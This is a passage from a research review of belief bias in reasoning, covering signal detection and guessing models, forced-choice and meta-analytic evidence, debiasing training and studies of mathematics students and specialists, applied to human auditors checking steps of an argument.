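In 2000, ten years before Dube and colleagues, Klauer and colleagues tried to separate reasoning from response bias with a different model. They assumed that a person either correctly works out whether an argument is valid or guesses. Belief could affect the chance of working it out, the guess, or both. Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, explain why ordinary experiments could not test this. For each level of believability, the model has at least three unknowns: the chance of recognising a valid argument,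 the chance of recognising an invalid one, and the tendency to guess "valid". But an ordinary experiment supplies only two numbers, the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments.

Klauer and colleagues obtained more data by telling three groups that one-sixth, half or five-sixths of the arguments were valid. They assumed that this information would change how people guessed but not how well they reasoned. They found that believability did affect the reasoning stage, but not in the way any existing account predicted. They proposed that most people build only one mental model, which includes a believable conclusion or the negation of an unbelievable one, much as in selective processing. Defenders of the mental-models account replied that they did not hold the version Klauer and colleagues had tested.

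Under the guessing model, the ROC should be a straight line. If a person recognises 40 per cent of valid arguments and 40 per cent of invalid ones, then as their tendency to guess "valid" rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the hit rate rises from 40 to 100 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 60 per cent, always by equal amounts. To check the shape, Dube and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 3 after each verdict, which turned two possible answers into six. They counted only the most confident "valid" answers first, then added the next most confident, and so on, which gave them several points to plot for each kind of argument.

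The points for believable and unbelievable arguments fell on nearly the same curve. In Dube and colleagues' second experiment, participants accepted 86 per cent of valid and 61 per cent of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68 per cent of valid and 32 per cent of invalid arguments when it was unbelievable. The simple formulas give a d′ of 0.80 for believable arguments and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, with c at −0.68 and 0 respectively. Dube and colleagues stated their conclusion in the paper's title, "it's a response bias effect".

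Klauer and Kellen defended the earlier guessing model in 2011. They argued that the ROC is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most studies of belief bias, and that the confidence ratings produced the curvature in the new data. They also reported that the guessing model fitted the old data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and the new data somewhat better. They showed that the new data were compatible with misinterpreted necessity, the account on which people rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out a conclusion.

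The guessing stage in such models covers everything that happens when a person fails to find the correct answer. Winiger and colleagues note that this includes faulty reasoning as well as a preference for one answer. An auditor who misunderstands the logic, thinking that a plausible answer need only be possible, could therefore appear in the statistics as having a "response bias".

### Forced choice

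Asking people which of two arguments is valid avoids much of this dispute. They can pick the one that seems stronger without needing a threshold for calling an argument valid, so a general readiness to say "valid" can't affect the result.

Trippas, Verde and Handley ran five forced-choice experiments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014). In the first two, participants saw both syllogisms at once, and belief had no detectable effect on their choices. In the third, participants could view only one set of premises at a time, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. The last two experiments repeated this result and found that it depended on participants' ability and thinking style.

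The third experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that belief only shifts the criterion, since the task had removed the criterion. The first two are equally hard to reconcile with the claim that belief always impairs reasoning. Seeing two sets of premises side by side may draw attention to a difference in structure that people examining a single argument must find themselves. An auditor normally looks at a single step, so the third experiment's conditions are closer to an audit.

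In an earlier study, *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013) analysed confidence ratings and found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. Rotello and Heit, who had helped develop the response-bias account, acknowledged that accuracy could change when people of higher ability judged complex syllogisms without a time limit.

### The evidence from 993 people

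By 2018 researchers had collected enough confidence ratings to deal with the pooling problem directly. Trippas and colleagues obtained the individual answers from 22 published and unpublished studies with 993 participants. They estimated how far each participant, each form of syllogism and each study departed from the average. People who had answered few questions contributed less to the result, and the whole group's answers helped make the estimates for those people more stable.

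Discriminability was almost the same for both kinds of conclusion, at 0.62 for believable ones (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). A difference within 0.01 of zero was about seven times as probable after the data as before. Because Trippas and colleagues estimated the two values separately, the intervals still allow a difference of up to about 0.3, but that is well below the difference of 0.76 calculated from the 1983 experiment.

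Both values are low. A person with a d′ of 0.62 would be right about 62 per cent of the time, given equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments and the best possible criterion. These participants would have made many mistakes even if belief had not influenced them.

Dube and colleagues had found that the curve for valid arguments was wider than the curve for invalid ones. If so, the simple formula for d′ gives misleading results, and researchers, including anyone testing auditors, must collect confidence ratings to measure discriminability properly. But Trippas and colleagues found that the curves were about equally wide once they allowed for differences between people. When they instead pooled the answers within each study, the valid curve for unbelievable arguments appeared 21 per cent wider than the invalid one, and both estimates of discriminability fell below 0.5. Pooling may therefore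 have produced the unequal widths in earlier work.

A new experiment, with a planned sample of 125 people online, tested whether the two curves have the same width. Participants saw two, three or four arguments with letters as terms and picked either the only valid one or the only invalid one. If the curves have the same width, both tasks should be equally difficult. With two, three and four arguments, participants found the valid one 64, 43 and 38 per cent of the time, and the invalid one 60, 43 and 34 per cent. These results support the use of plain valid-or-invalid answers, although the simple model fit less well in one study where participants made very few mistakes.

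The average across all 22 studies may still hide opposite effects in different people. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed the largest study and found that belief did affect how well the more analytical participants could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Almost all the studies also took their syllogisms from the same 16 forms, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about arguments in general.

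Another possible limitation is the number of arguments each participant judged. Klauer and colleagues had given people 8 to 12 arguments, while most of the later studies used 32 to 64. People may put less effort into each argument in a long series, which could hide an effect of belief on careful reasoning. Winiger and colleagues therefore gave 354 people only eight arguments each and let them answer "I don't know", which supplied the extra information the guessing model needs. People who had failed to work out the answer guessed "valid" about 70 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable and about 40 per cent when it was not. The evidence on whether belief also affected reasoning was inconclusive. Participants earned ten cents, plus a possible bonus of fifty, so they may not have put much effort into the short test either.

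### A lower criterion or a stronger impression

Belief might make an argument seem stronger, although the phrase "response bias" suggests that people assess the argument fairly and then apply a double standard. An auditor who already thinks that drug D belongs to group X may feel that the child answers support this conclusion well, without relaxing any standard.

In the standard signal detection model, these two explanations produce identical results. The invented auditor accepted 93 per cent of valid and 69 per cent of invalid steps after moving the criterion from 1 to −0.5. Suppose instead that the criterion stays at 1 for every step, but a believable answer adds 1.5 to the felt strength of any argument. The centre of the invalid curve moves from 0 to 1.5 and that of the valid curve from 1 to 2.5. Both centres are then as far from the criterion as they were before, so the auditor again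 accepts 93 and 69 per cent. Because acceptance rates depend only on the distance between the criterion and the curves, collecting more answers cannot show which of them moved.

Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, raised this objection against a study that had applied signal detection theory to arguments with "if". They also doubted that people change their criterion from one argument to the next, because memory experiments suggest that people seldom do. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2015), in *Alleviating the concerns with the SDT approach to reasoning*, conceded that the model cannot distinguish a lower criterion from an equal rise in the strength of valid and invalid arguments, but pointed out that it can distinguish both from a change in accuracy. They added that people in memory experiments do adjust the criterion from item to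 item when the items differ visibly, as believable and unbelievable conclusions do.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to get around the problem by showing one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief merely makes arguments seem stronger, each group will set its criterion to suit the arguments it sees, and both should end up accepting similar proportions. If people instead demand less evidence for what they already believe, the group that sees believable conclusions should still accept more of them.

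In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017), 40 students saw only believable conclusions and accepted 82 per cent of valid and 58 per cent of invalid arguments. Another 39 saw only unbelievable conclusions and accepted 75 and 34 per cent. In a separate experiment, 38 students who saw both kinds showed much the same pattern. Because participants gave their verdict before rating their confidence, Stephens and colleagues fitted a model in which confidence depends on a slightly altered memory of the argument's strength. Requiring d′ to be equal for the believable and unbelievable groups did not worsen the model's fit, but requiring the criterion to be equal made it much worse.

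This is the best evidence for a change in the criterion, but it relies on the assumption that each group would adapt fully to the arguments it was given. All the students first worked through two valid and two invalid practice problems stated in letters, and they had spent years judging arguments outside the laboratory. Either experience could have given both groups the same criterion from the start. The believable group would then still have accepted more arguments if believable arguments seemed stronger. The finding of equal discriminability also depends on the more elaborate model, since the simple formula gives a d′ of 0.71 for the believable group and 1.09 for the unbelievable one.

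### What the difference means for an audit

These experiments tested students and online volunteers on syllogisms, so we can only infer how the results apply to auditors. If belief only moves the threshold, the auditor still has useful information about which steps are valid, and the people running the audit can in principle recover it. They would first have to measure how much more readily the auditor accepts plausible answers. They could then require a higher rating when the answer is plausible, provided the auditor rates the strength of each step.

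The invented auditor shows what this could achieve. With the criterion at −0.5 for believable answers, a pass multiplies the odds that the step is valid by 93/69, or about 1.35. Raising the criterion to 1 increases that factor to 50/16, or a little over 3, the same as for unbelievable answers, but the auditor then rejects half of the valid steps. If the auditor reports only "pass" or "reject", less can be corrected, because nobody can tell afterwards which passes were marginal. The organisers could still give less weight to a pass when the answer was plausible.

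Raising the requirement for plausible arguments also works if belief makes them all seem stronger by an equal amount, because it cancels the increase. An audit can therefore use this correction without resolving the dispute between Stephens and colleagues and their critics. The dispute matters more when trying to change the auditor's behaviour. Advice to be stricter with plausible answers addresses a lenient criterion, but if belief has changed how strong the argument seems, the auditor may think they are already applying the usual standard.

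Lost discriminability is a more serious fault because adjusting the criterion cannot restore it. If d′ were 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, as the pooled 1983 figures suggest, an auditor using the best criterion for each would judge about 63 per cent of plausible steps correctly, compared with 76 per cent of implausible ones. To do better on the plausible steps, the auditor would need to reason better or get additional evidence.

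Averaged over all participants, the evidence favours a shift in how readily people accept conclusions, with little or no loss in their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. But the losses researchers found occurred when able people judged complex arguments, saw one set of premises at a time and had no time limit. An expert auditor working through a difficult tree would usually meet all these conditions, so it would be unsafe to assume that correcting the threshold is enough.

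## Attempts to instruct and train the bias away

Ideally, auditors would resist the bias themselves, so that nobody had to correct their verdicts afterwards. The easiest method is to tell them what to ignore. The emphatic instructions of 1983 failed to prevent the bias, but they had not explained what it means for a conclusion to follow. Later researchers tried to explain this.

### Clearer instructions

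In the last of their five experiments, Newstead and colleagues told one group to reject any conclusion that the premises made merely possible. Neilens (2005) reports in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking* that the belief-by-logic interaction then disappeared. The misinterpreted necessity account predicts this result, because the instructions corrected the confusion that, on this account, causes the bias.

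Evans, Newstead, Allen and Pollard tried to repeat the result in 1994. In their first experiment, the bias persisted under the same instructions. The second copied the earlier condition exactly, including the problems with neutral conclusions, and believability still affected the answers. For the third, they wrote new instructions that put no special stress on necessity. The new instructions showed a syllogism in letters, explained that "some" means "at least one and possibly all", and repeatedly told participants to use only the information in the premises. Belief still affected the answers, but less than before, mainly because participants accepted fewer invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

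The new instructions did not make people better at logic, measured by how much more often they accepted valid arguments than invalid ones. They may simply have become more cautious, as Evans and colleagues suggested. Crane (2015) reports in *Debiasing Reasoning* that Heit and Rotello reached a similar view in 2014, after their signal detection analyses showed that attempts to reduce the bias had changed only response bias.

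Telling people to take the premises as true has worked no better with arguments that use "if". In two experiments, people drew fewer inferences from statements they disbelieved, whether or not the inferences were valid. In the first experiment, only some people were asked to assume the premises, and the effect was just as strong in them as in the others. People in these experiments doubted a premise, whereas in most studies of belief bias they doubt the conclusion. An auditor who doubts that all drugs in group X are safe in pregnancy may therefore be reluctant to draw any conclusion from that statement, even when told to take the child answers as given.

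Warning people that they might have to defend their answers did not remove the bias either. Neilens describes an experiment in which Klaczynski and Gordon told participants that they would have to come back the following week to justify any careless or inaccurate answers. The participants reasoned better overall, but their beliefs influenced them as much as before.

### Training in a statistical rule

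Neilens, Handley and Newstead tried teaching people to use the law of large numbers to evaluate arguments. According to this law, the larger a random sample is, the closer it is likely to be to the population it came from. The three researchers reported two experiments in *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009), and Neilens's thesis gives the details.

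In the first experiment, 30 of 60 undergraduates received 40 minutes of training. They read about sampling, watched the experimenter draw 1, 4 or 25 beads at a time from a jar of red and white beads, and studied three worked examples. About a week later they evaluated arguments that drew conclusions about whole occupations from very little evidence. In one, a journalist who knows an aerobics instructor who likes alcohol, cigarettes and fried food concludes that aerobics instructors are among the unhealthiest people. That conclusion contradicts a stereotype, while other arguments had conclusions that fitted one or were neutral.

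The students rated how strong each argument's conclusion was, given the evidence, and how convinced they were, then explained their ratings in writing. Neilens scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it used statistical reasoning, so the maximum was 6 for the three arguments of each kind. Untrained students averaged 2.3 when the conclusion contradicted a stereotype and 1.5 when it fitted one, so they were more likely to notice a small sample when they disliked the result. Trained students averaged 3.4 and 3.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

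The second experiment tested 90 students, with no delay after the training. It also included a group who received no training but got long written instructions to treat all the information as true and set aside their own beliefs. The table shows the average scores for the written explanations and the average ratings of the conclusion's strength, which could range from 3 to 27.

| Measure | Group | Conclusion fits stereotype | Conclusion contradicts stereotype |
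|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reasoning in writing | Untrained | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| | Told to set beliefs aside | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| | Trained | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Rated strength of conclusion | Untrained | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| | Told to set beliefs aside | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| | Trained | 11.8 | 7.0 |

Training again removed the effect of belief from the written explanations, but students still gave higher ratings to conclusions that fitted a stereotype. The instructions to set beliefs aside had no reliable effect on the explanations, but they led students to rate all the arguments as stronger, perhaps because students who assumed the information was true had one less reason to mark an argument down. Telling auditors to take the child answers as true could likewise make them more lenient towards the step itself.

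In both experiments, trained students gave higher validity ratings than untrained students to studies with large samples but a flawed design, possibly because they had learned to be impressed by large samples. One problem described a study in which builders talked to a man while teachers, solicitors and shop assistants talked to a woman, and the researcher concluded from their behaviour that builders were the most politically correct. In the second experiment, 60 per cent of the trained students also complained at least once that a sample was too small, which no untrained student did.

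Students were also much better at finding the design flaws when they disliked the conclusion. In the first experiment, untrained students scored 3.5 out of 6 for studies that contradicted a stereotype and 1.1 for studies that supported one. Trained students scored almost the same.

### Ratings and written reasons

Neilens attributes the difference between the two measures to how much thought each requires. People can give a rating quickly by intuition, but they have to think about the evidence to write an explanation, and they use the rule they have learned only when they do that thinking.

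Another possibility is that the measures recorded different things. The score for an explanation showed whether a student had mentioned the sample, not how much it had counted in the student's judgment. A student could object to a small sample in both cases and still think the stereotypical conclusion better supported. Training would then have made students' explanations even-handed but not their ratings. Neilens points out that it can be rational to find a claim less persuasive when it contradicts what one already knows. That may excuse the ratings of how convinced students were, but it is a weaker excuse for the ratings in the table, where students judged the strength of the conclusion given the evidence.

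On either explanation, an audit that collects only a score for each step may collect judgments coloured by belief, even from well-trained auditors. Written reasons would provide better information about the argument, but they would help only if someone used them to reach or check the verdict. The students gave their ratings before they wrote anything, so the experiments don't show whether writing first would have made the ratings fairer.

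Asking people for a reason after they answer is not enough by itself to remove the bias. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, 130 people read that all flowers fade and all roses fade, judged whether it followed that all roses are flowers, and were then asked "Why?" Only 4 per cent of the untrained participants and 10 per cent of the trained ones correctly said that it did not follow. In the 1983 experiments, too, students who had to explain their answers were as biased as those who did not.

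### Whether belief comes first

Neilens's explanation draws on the default-interventionist account, a widely held view of reasoning. On this view, people first reach a quick answer based on belief, and sometimes correct it through slower logical thinking. Instructions and training would then work by making people more willing or more able to correct that answer.

Handley and colleagues tested this view in the five experiments of *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (2011), where people judged either whether a conclusion followed from the premises or whether it was believable. A person judging only whether it is believable that thalidomide is safe in pregnancy can ignore the premises. If belief comes first, judging believability should be fast, and the validity of the argument should not affect it.

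Validity interfered with judgments of believability more than believability interfered with judgments of validity. This was true when each person made only one kind of judgment, when a cue before each problem showed which kind to make, and when the cue appeared only with the conclusion. In the later experiments, people also took longer to judge believability than validity. In further studies, Handley and co-authors found that validity also affects how much people like a statement and even how bright they think the print is.

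These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use logic only to correct an answer they have already reached from belief. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, argued instead for a parallel-processing model, similar to the one Stupple and Ball had favoured. In such a model, people assess logic and belief at the same time, and whichever assessment is easier can interfere with the other. Belief would then interfere most with judgments of logic when the argument is hard to follow, as the 1983 syllogisms were.

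Some psychologists concluded from experiments that people have "logical intuitions", a quick and effortless sense of whether an argument is valid. If they are right, even a hurried auditor might sense that something was wrong with a bad step. But the valid arguments in these experiments also differed from the invalid ones in wording and structure, and people may have been reacting to those differences.

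*Logical intuition is not really about logic* (Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, 2022) separated the two possibilities by using arguments that feel valid but are not. Suppose that if a drug is in group X, it lengthens the QT interval, and that drug D lengthens it. D may or may not be in group X, but "D is in group X" seems to follow much more than "D is not in group X" does. In three experiments with 113, 137 and 254 people, this false appearance of validity interfered with judgments of believability as much as real validity did. *Illusory intuitive inferences* (Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth, 2023) attributed these intuitions to matching heuristics, which rely on superficial similarities between premises and conclusion.

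Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, found that many people experience such arguments as valid. Their two experiments, with 248 participants in all, used the form just described and a related one (D is not in group X, so D does not lengthen the QT interval). After the researchers accounted for believability and the answer each person chose, people were generally as fast and as confident with invalid arguments as with valid ones. Earlier studies had sometimes found signs of conflict where there should have been none, and these signs disappeared when the researchers reclassified the invalid arguments as valid.

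Logic can thus influence people before their beliefs determine their answer, but they may be responding only to a resemblance to a good argument. An auditor considering "D is in group X" may find it plausible and also feel that it follows. The auditor then senses no conflict and has no reason to slow down, so the organisers of an audit cannot rely on hesitation or low confidence to reveal bad steps of this kind.

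### Ability and time

Choosing more able auditors should raise accuracy, but it may not reduce the bias. Robison and Unsworth (2017) examined this in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*. They measured how well students could hold information in mind while doing something else, such as remembering letters while solving sums. The students then judged 16 syllogisms, with clear instructions to assume the premises were true and ignore whether the conclusion was true.

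In the first experiment, 157 students judged 88 per cent of the non-conflict items correctly but only 56 per cent of the conflict items. Students with better working memory were somewhat more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.23), but believability affected them about as much as it affected the others. A second experiment with 122 students had the same result. Klaczynski and colleagues had found something similar when people criticised flawed experiments. People with higher verbal ability gave better criticism but were no less inclined to be harsher on unwelcome results.

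Robison and Unsworth cite a 1999 study by Sá, West and Stanovich in which abler people did show less bias. An earlier study by Stanovich and West had used only conflict items, so its correlation with ability might have reflected better reasoning in general rather than less bias. Robison and Unsworth's own measure of bias was rough because each student judged only four syllogisms of each kind, which would make a modest relationship with ability hard to detect.

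Their second experiment also included syllogisms made of nonsense words, about which nobody has any beliefs. Students wrongly accepted 46 per cent of the invalid nonsense arguments, compared with 47 per cent of invalid arguments whose conclusions were believable and 18 per cent of those whose conclusions were not. There were only two invalid nonsense items, but the figures suggest that disbelief reduced students' acceptance of invalid arguments more than belief increased it. If so, an auditor who completely ignored the content of a plausible answer might still pass nearly half of the invalid steps.

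More time reduces people's reliance on belief, but it may also let belief affect how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In *Rapid responding increases belief bias* (2005), Evans and Curtis-Holmes found that people given only ten seconds to judge each syllogism relied more on belief and gave fewer logically correct answers. Yet Trippas and colleagues found in 2013 that under time pressure, believability no longer affected how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. It also had no such effect on people of low cognitive capacity.

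These findings are compatible if belief works in two ways. People in a hurry can use it as a shortcut, accepting what they believe and rejecting what they do not, which changes the criterion. People with time and ability can reason about the argument, but they may try harder when the conclusion is unbelievable, and so become better at judging unbelievable conclusions in particular. *Better but still biased* (2015) traced this second effect to a tendency to think analytically and found that this tendency accounted for the apparent role of ability. A careful specialist with enough time may therefore make fewer mistakes than a hurried one but still check surprising answers more thoroughly than expected ones.

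In the experiments on arguments with "if", time pressure did not increase the bias, although people drew far fewer inferences. More able participants were only slightly less influenced by belief. Slowing auditors down may therefore do little to help those who are reluctant to reason from a child answer they doubt.

### Short explanations of the correct answer

The most encouraging results come from brief training on other reasoning problems. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Participants solved two sets of such problems and read a short explanation of the solution in between. For each problem,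 they gave a first answer under time pressure while keeping something else in mind, and then a second answer after thinking it over.

After the explanation, most participants were right at the first attempt and no longer had to correct themselves. The third study in *From bias to sound intuiting* found that the improvement lasted at least two months. The same kind of training worked for just as long on problems in which a stereotype suggests the wrong answer. It also worked with 147 native French speakers in *Adieu Bias*, by Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues. In *Boosting Debiasing* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), training with animated videos still had a detectable effect after two months. However, *Boosting Debiasing*, which tested repeated training on 120 adults, started from the observation that a sizeable group remain biased after a single explanation.

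Training of this kind may not transfer to belief bias. The bat-and-ball problem has a single trap, which people can avoid in every version once they understand it. An invalid step can go wrong in many ways, and people can't tell from a plausible answer which error to look for. Boissin, Caparos and De Neys titled their 2023 paper on syllogisms *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?* Practice without explanation does not seem to solve the problem. When 100 people solved syllogisms in two sessions a week apart, they improved during the first session but not the second, and only on syllogisms that had a valid conclusion. They became no better at recognising when nothing followed, which is the skill an auditor needs to stop a plausible but invalid step.

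## Specialists judging arguments in their own fields

Specialists have had years of training in their subject, while participants in the training experiments had at most an hour or two, so specialists might resist belief bias where students do not. But most people in belief-bias experiments were students judging statements about cigarettes or police dogs, and researchers have hardly ever given specialists conflict items from their own field. Most of the evidence comes from two related kinds of study. Some tested whether people who study mathematics are better at judging what follows, usually with arguments that nobody has beliefs about. Others tested whether scientists rate a study more highly when they like its result, but did not have them judge whether a conclusion followed from premises.

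Expertise could both help and harm. A pharmacologist checking whether "D is in group X" follows from the premises may immediately think of an antibiotic as a counterexample. But the pharmacologist also has firmer opinions than a student about which group D belongs to, and so has a stronger opinion to set aside.

### Mathematics students and arguments with "if"

People have claimed since Plato that studying mathematics improves reasoning in general, a view known as the theory of formal discipline. Inglis and Simpson tested it in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study* (2008) by comparing 31 mathematics undergraduates with 34 arts and social science undergraduates. Each student judged 32 arguments about imaginary pairs of letters and numbers, eight in each of four forms. The table shows how many arguments of each form the students accepted on average. Its examples all use the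 rule "If the letter is D, then the number is 4".

| Inference | Valid? | Arts students | Mathematics students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is D, so the number is 4 | Yes | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| The number is not 4, so the letter is not D | Yes | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| The number is 4, so the letter is D | No | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| The letter is not D, so the number is not 4 | No | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The mathematics students were far better than the arts students at rejecting the invalid forms, but not significantly better at accepting the valid ones. The third form contains the same mistake as the step to "D is in group X". Across the forms, the mathematics students accepted 84 per cent of valid and 18 per cent of invalid arguments, while the arts students accepted 78 and 60 per cent. The simple formulas give a d′ of about 1.9 for the mathematics students and 0.5 for the arts students. These values are approximate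 because they come from pooled answers, but the difference is very large. A "yes" from a mathematics student multiplied the odds that an argument was valid by nearly five, compared with 1.3 for an arts student.

The skill also seems to matter for real mathematics. Alcock, Bailey and colleagues tested undergraduates starting proof-based courses and gave their finding as the paper's title, *The ability to reject invalid logical inferences predicts proof comprehension and mathematics performance*.

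Even so, the mathematics students did not judge by logical form alone. Inglis and Simpson put "not" in different parts of the rule, so that the conclusion of the second inference in the table sometimes contained "not" and sometimes didn't, as in "the letter is D". The mathematics students accepted this valid form 85 per cent of the time when the conclusion contained "not" and 52 per cent when it didn't. The arts students showed a similar gap. Another irrelevant feature affected only the arts students, who accepted fewer inferences when they had to work out for themselves that "the letter is R" means the letter is not D. People with mathematical training can therefore resist one distraction but not another, so those who reason well about letters and numbers may still be swayed by their beliefs.

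### Training or selection

People who already reason well may choose to study mathematics, so the comparison does not show that studying it made the difference. In a follow-up by Inglis and Simpson (2009), mathematics students reasoned better than other students of similar intelligence when they arrived at university, and did not improve over the following year. Inglis and Simpson therefore questioned whether either general intelligence or university study explained the gap. They suggested that earlier study might have improved the mathematics students' reasoning, or that people who think more reflectively go on to study mathematics.

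In *Advanced Mathematics and Deductive Reasoning Skills*, Attridge (2013) looked for an earlier effect by testing 44 mathematics students and 38 English literature students at the beginning and end of their first year of study after the age of 16. The two groups responded similarly to the letter-and-number arguments at the beginning. By the end, the mathematics students accepted fewer arguments of both invalid forms, while the literature students had not changed significantly. The result held after she controlled for earlier grades, intelligence and the tendency to give quick intuitive answers. This favours training over selection as the explanation, although the students chose their own subjects and the groups may have differed in ways she did not measure.

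However, the mathematics students also became less willing to accept a valid form. Their acceptance of "the number is not 4, so the letter is not D" fell from 6.2 to 5.4 out of eight. Attridge thought that mathematics lessons teach students to assume the first part of an "if" statement and work forwards, so they come to treat cases where the first part is false as irrelevant. An auditor with this habit would reliably reject the step to "D is in group X". But given the child answers "all drugs in group X lengthen the QT interval" and "D does not lengthen it", the auditor might also wrongly reject the conclusion that D is not in group X.

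### Mathematics students on conflict items

Attridge also gave both groups 12 syllogisms with everyday content, four of which were conflict items. She measured belief bias by subtracting the number of conflict items a student judged correctly from the number of non-conflict items judged correctly. Over the year, the bias changed no more in the mathematics students than in the literature students. The mathematics students had learned some mathematics, since their average on a mathematics test rose from 4.8 to 7.0 out of 15. But their course included no proofs, and four conflict items per student give only a rough measure of the bias.

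A second study followed undergraduates through their first year of mathematics or psychology. The mathematics students took a module that covered "if" statements and truth tables. Attridge gave the students 16 arguments about real-world issues, half of them based on an unbelievable rule. One such rule was that if third-world debt is cancelled, poverty will worsen. Given that poverty does not worsen, it follows that the debt is not cancelled, whether or not one believes the rule.

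The mathematics students were much better at rejecting the invalid arguments. At the start of the year, they accepted an average of 0.7 of the four arguments of one invalid form and 0.8 of the four of the other, while the psychology students accepted 2.4 and 2.3. But Attridge found no significant difference in belief bias between the groups and no change over the year. On a scale from −8 to 8, with 0 meaning no bias, the mathematics students averaged 0.3 at the start and the psychology students 0.6, so training had little bias to reduce in either group. Only 28 psychology students completed this task at the end of the year, so Attridge could easily have missed a moderate difference.

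These are the closest tests of mathematical training on conflict items, and they provide no evidence that it reduces the bias. They also used topics on which mathematics students are not experts. A specialist auditor would bring expert knowledge and a strong opinion to an argument about debt, while a mathematics student has no such knowledge and perhaps no strong opinion.

### Believability within mathematics

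To test people in mathematics on their own subject, researchers need mathematical statements that are all true but differ in how believable they seem. Alcock and Davies (2024) describe the first step in *Believability in mathematical conditionals*. They asked six mathematics education researchers to write "if" statements on a range of topics, some more believable than others. Mathematics education researchers and undergraduates then saw the statements in pairs and chose the more believable one. Alcock and Davies used these choices to calculate a believability score for every statement.

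In *Believability and Mathematical Reasoning*, Alcock (2025) reports that the researchers and undergraduates broadly agreed. Both groups found it highly believable that if a number is a multiple of 6, it is a multiple of 3. True statements seemed more believable on average than false ones. But people found it fairly believable that if *x* is an integer, then *x*² is greater than *x*, although this is false for 0 and 1. They found it less believable that any four-sided figure with an angle of more than 180 degrees can tile a surface without gaps, although this is true.

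Alcock, Davies and Inglis used true statements from this collection to test which inferences mathematics undergraduates accept. In January 2025 Alcock wrote that early results indicated an effect of believability and informative differences between students, but gave no figures. If the effect is confirmed, studying a subject that teaches reasoning from stated assumptions does not prevent students' beliefs from influencing which inferences they accept.

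This test varies how believable a premise is, as the earlier experiments on everyday "if" arguments did. Alcock's early results suggest that students are also reluctant to reason from mathematical rules they doubt, even true rules in a subject they have studied.

### How known examples help and mislead

Knowledge of a subject can also improve judgments of validity by supplying counterexamples. Braithwaite and Rafferty examined this in four studies, reported in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025). Participants judged inferences from true algebraic rules, such as "If *m* and *n* are both even, then *m* + *n* is even". The researchers told them to use only the statements provided and ignore anything else they knew about mathematics.

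The students still used what they knew. In the first study, of 84 undergraduates, those who were better at algebra judged the algebraic inferences more accurately, even after Braithwaite and Rafferty controlled for how well they reasoned about everyday events and invented categories. In the second, 99 undergraduates thought aloud and mentioned examples on 22 per cent of the algebra problems. One student, asked whether *m* and *n* must both be even if their sum is even, thought of seven plus three and correctly said no. Another tried three plus two and six plus three, noticed that both sums were odd, and decided that both numbers had to be even. Those two examples couldn't settle the question, because the premise stated that the sum was even. The second student found cases that fitted the conclusion but didn't look for one that would refute it, much as selective processing would predict for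 a conclusion that seems right.

In the third study, 87 people had to produce examples themselves, such as two numbers that are not both even but have an even sum. People who could do this were better at judging the inferences, and the best predictor of judging a particular inference correctly was knowing the examples relevant to it. When people failed to produce a correct example, 62 per cent of the time they said that none existed.

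Braithwaite and Rafferty tested whether examples caused the improvement by having 103 undergraduates sort examples for half of the rules and correcting any mistakes. For those rules, the students then rejected 54 per cent of inferences of the same form as "the sum is even, so both numbers are even", compared with 43 per cent for the rules without training. Training raised the rejection rate for the other invalid form from 49 to 65 per cent. It did not reduce acceptance of valid inferences, and it raised acceptance of the harder valid form from 80 to 87 per cent.

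None of the participants were mathematicians, but the result suggests that specialists have an advantage because they know more examples than other people. A pharmacologist who remembers the antibiotic can reject the step to "D is in group X" without any training in logic. The short exercise also improved judgments of invalid arguments, unlike the syllogism practice described earlier. But it improved them one rule at a time, and an auditor faces new rules at every step.

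Relying on known examples can lead specialists to accept invalid arguments and reject valid ones. An argument is invalid if a counterexample is possible, even if nobody has met one. If every drug that a pharmacologist knows to lengthen the QT interval happens to be in group X, the pharmacologist will recall no counterexample, and the invalid step will seem sound. Specialists also know exceptions to rules they should take as given. Braithwaite and Rafferty cite earlier findings that people are less willing to infer that a cup will break from the rule "if a cup is dropped, then it will break", because they can think of cups that survive. True mathematical rules have no exceptions, so the algebra studies could not reveal this problem. In medicine, a specialist who knows of one harmless drug in group X may reject a valid step that starts from "all drugs in group X lengthen the QT interval".

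### Scientists and results they agree with

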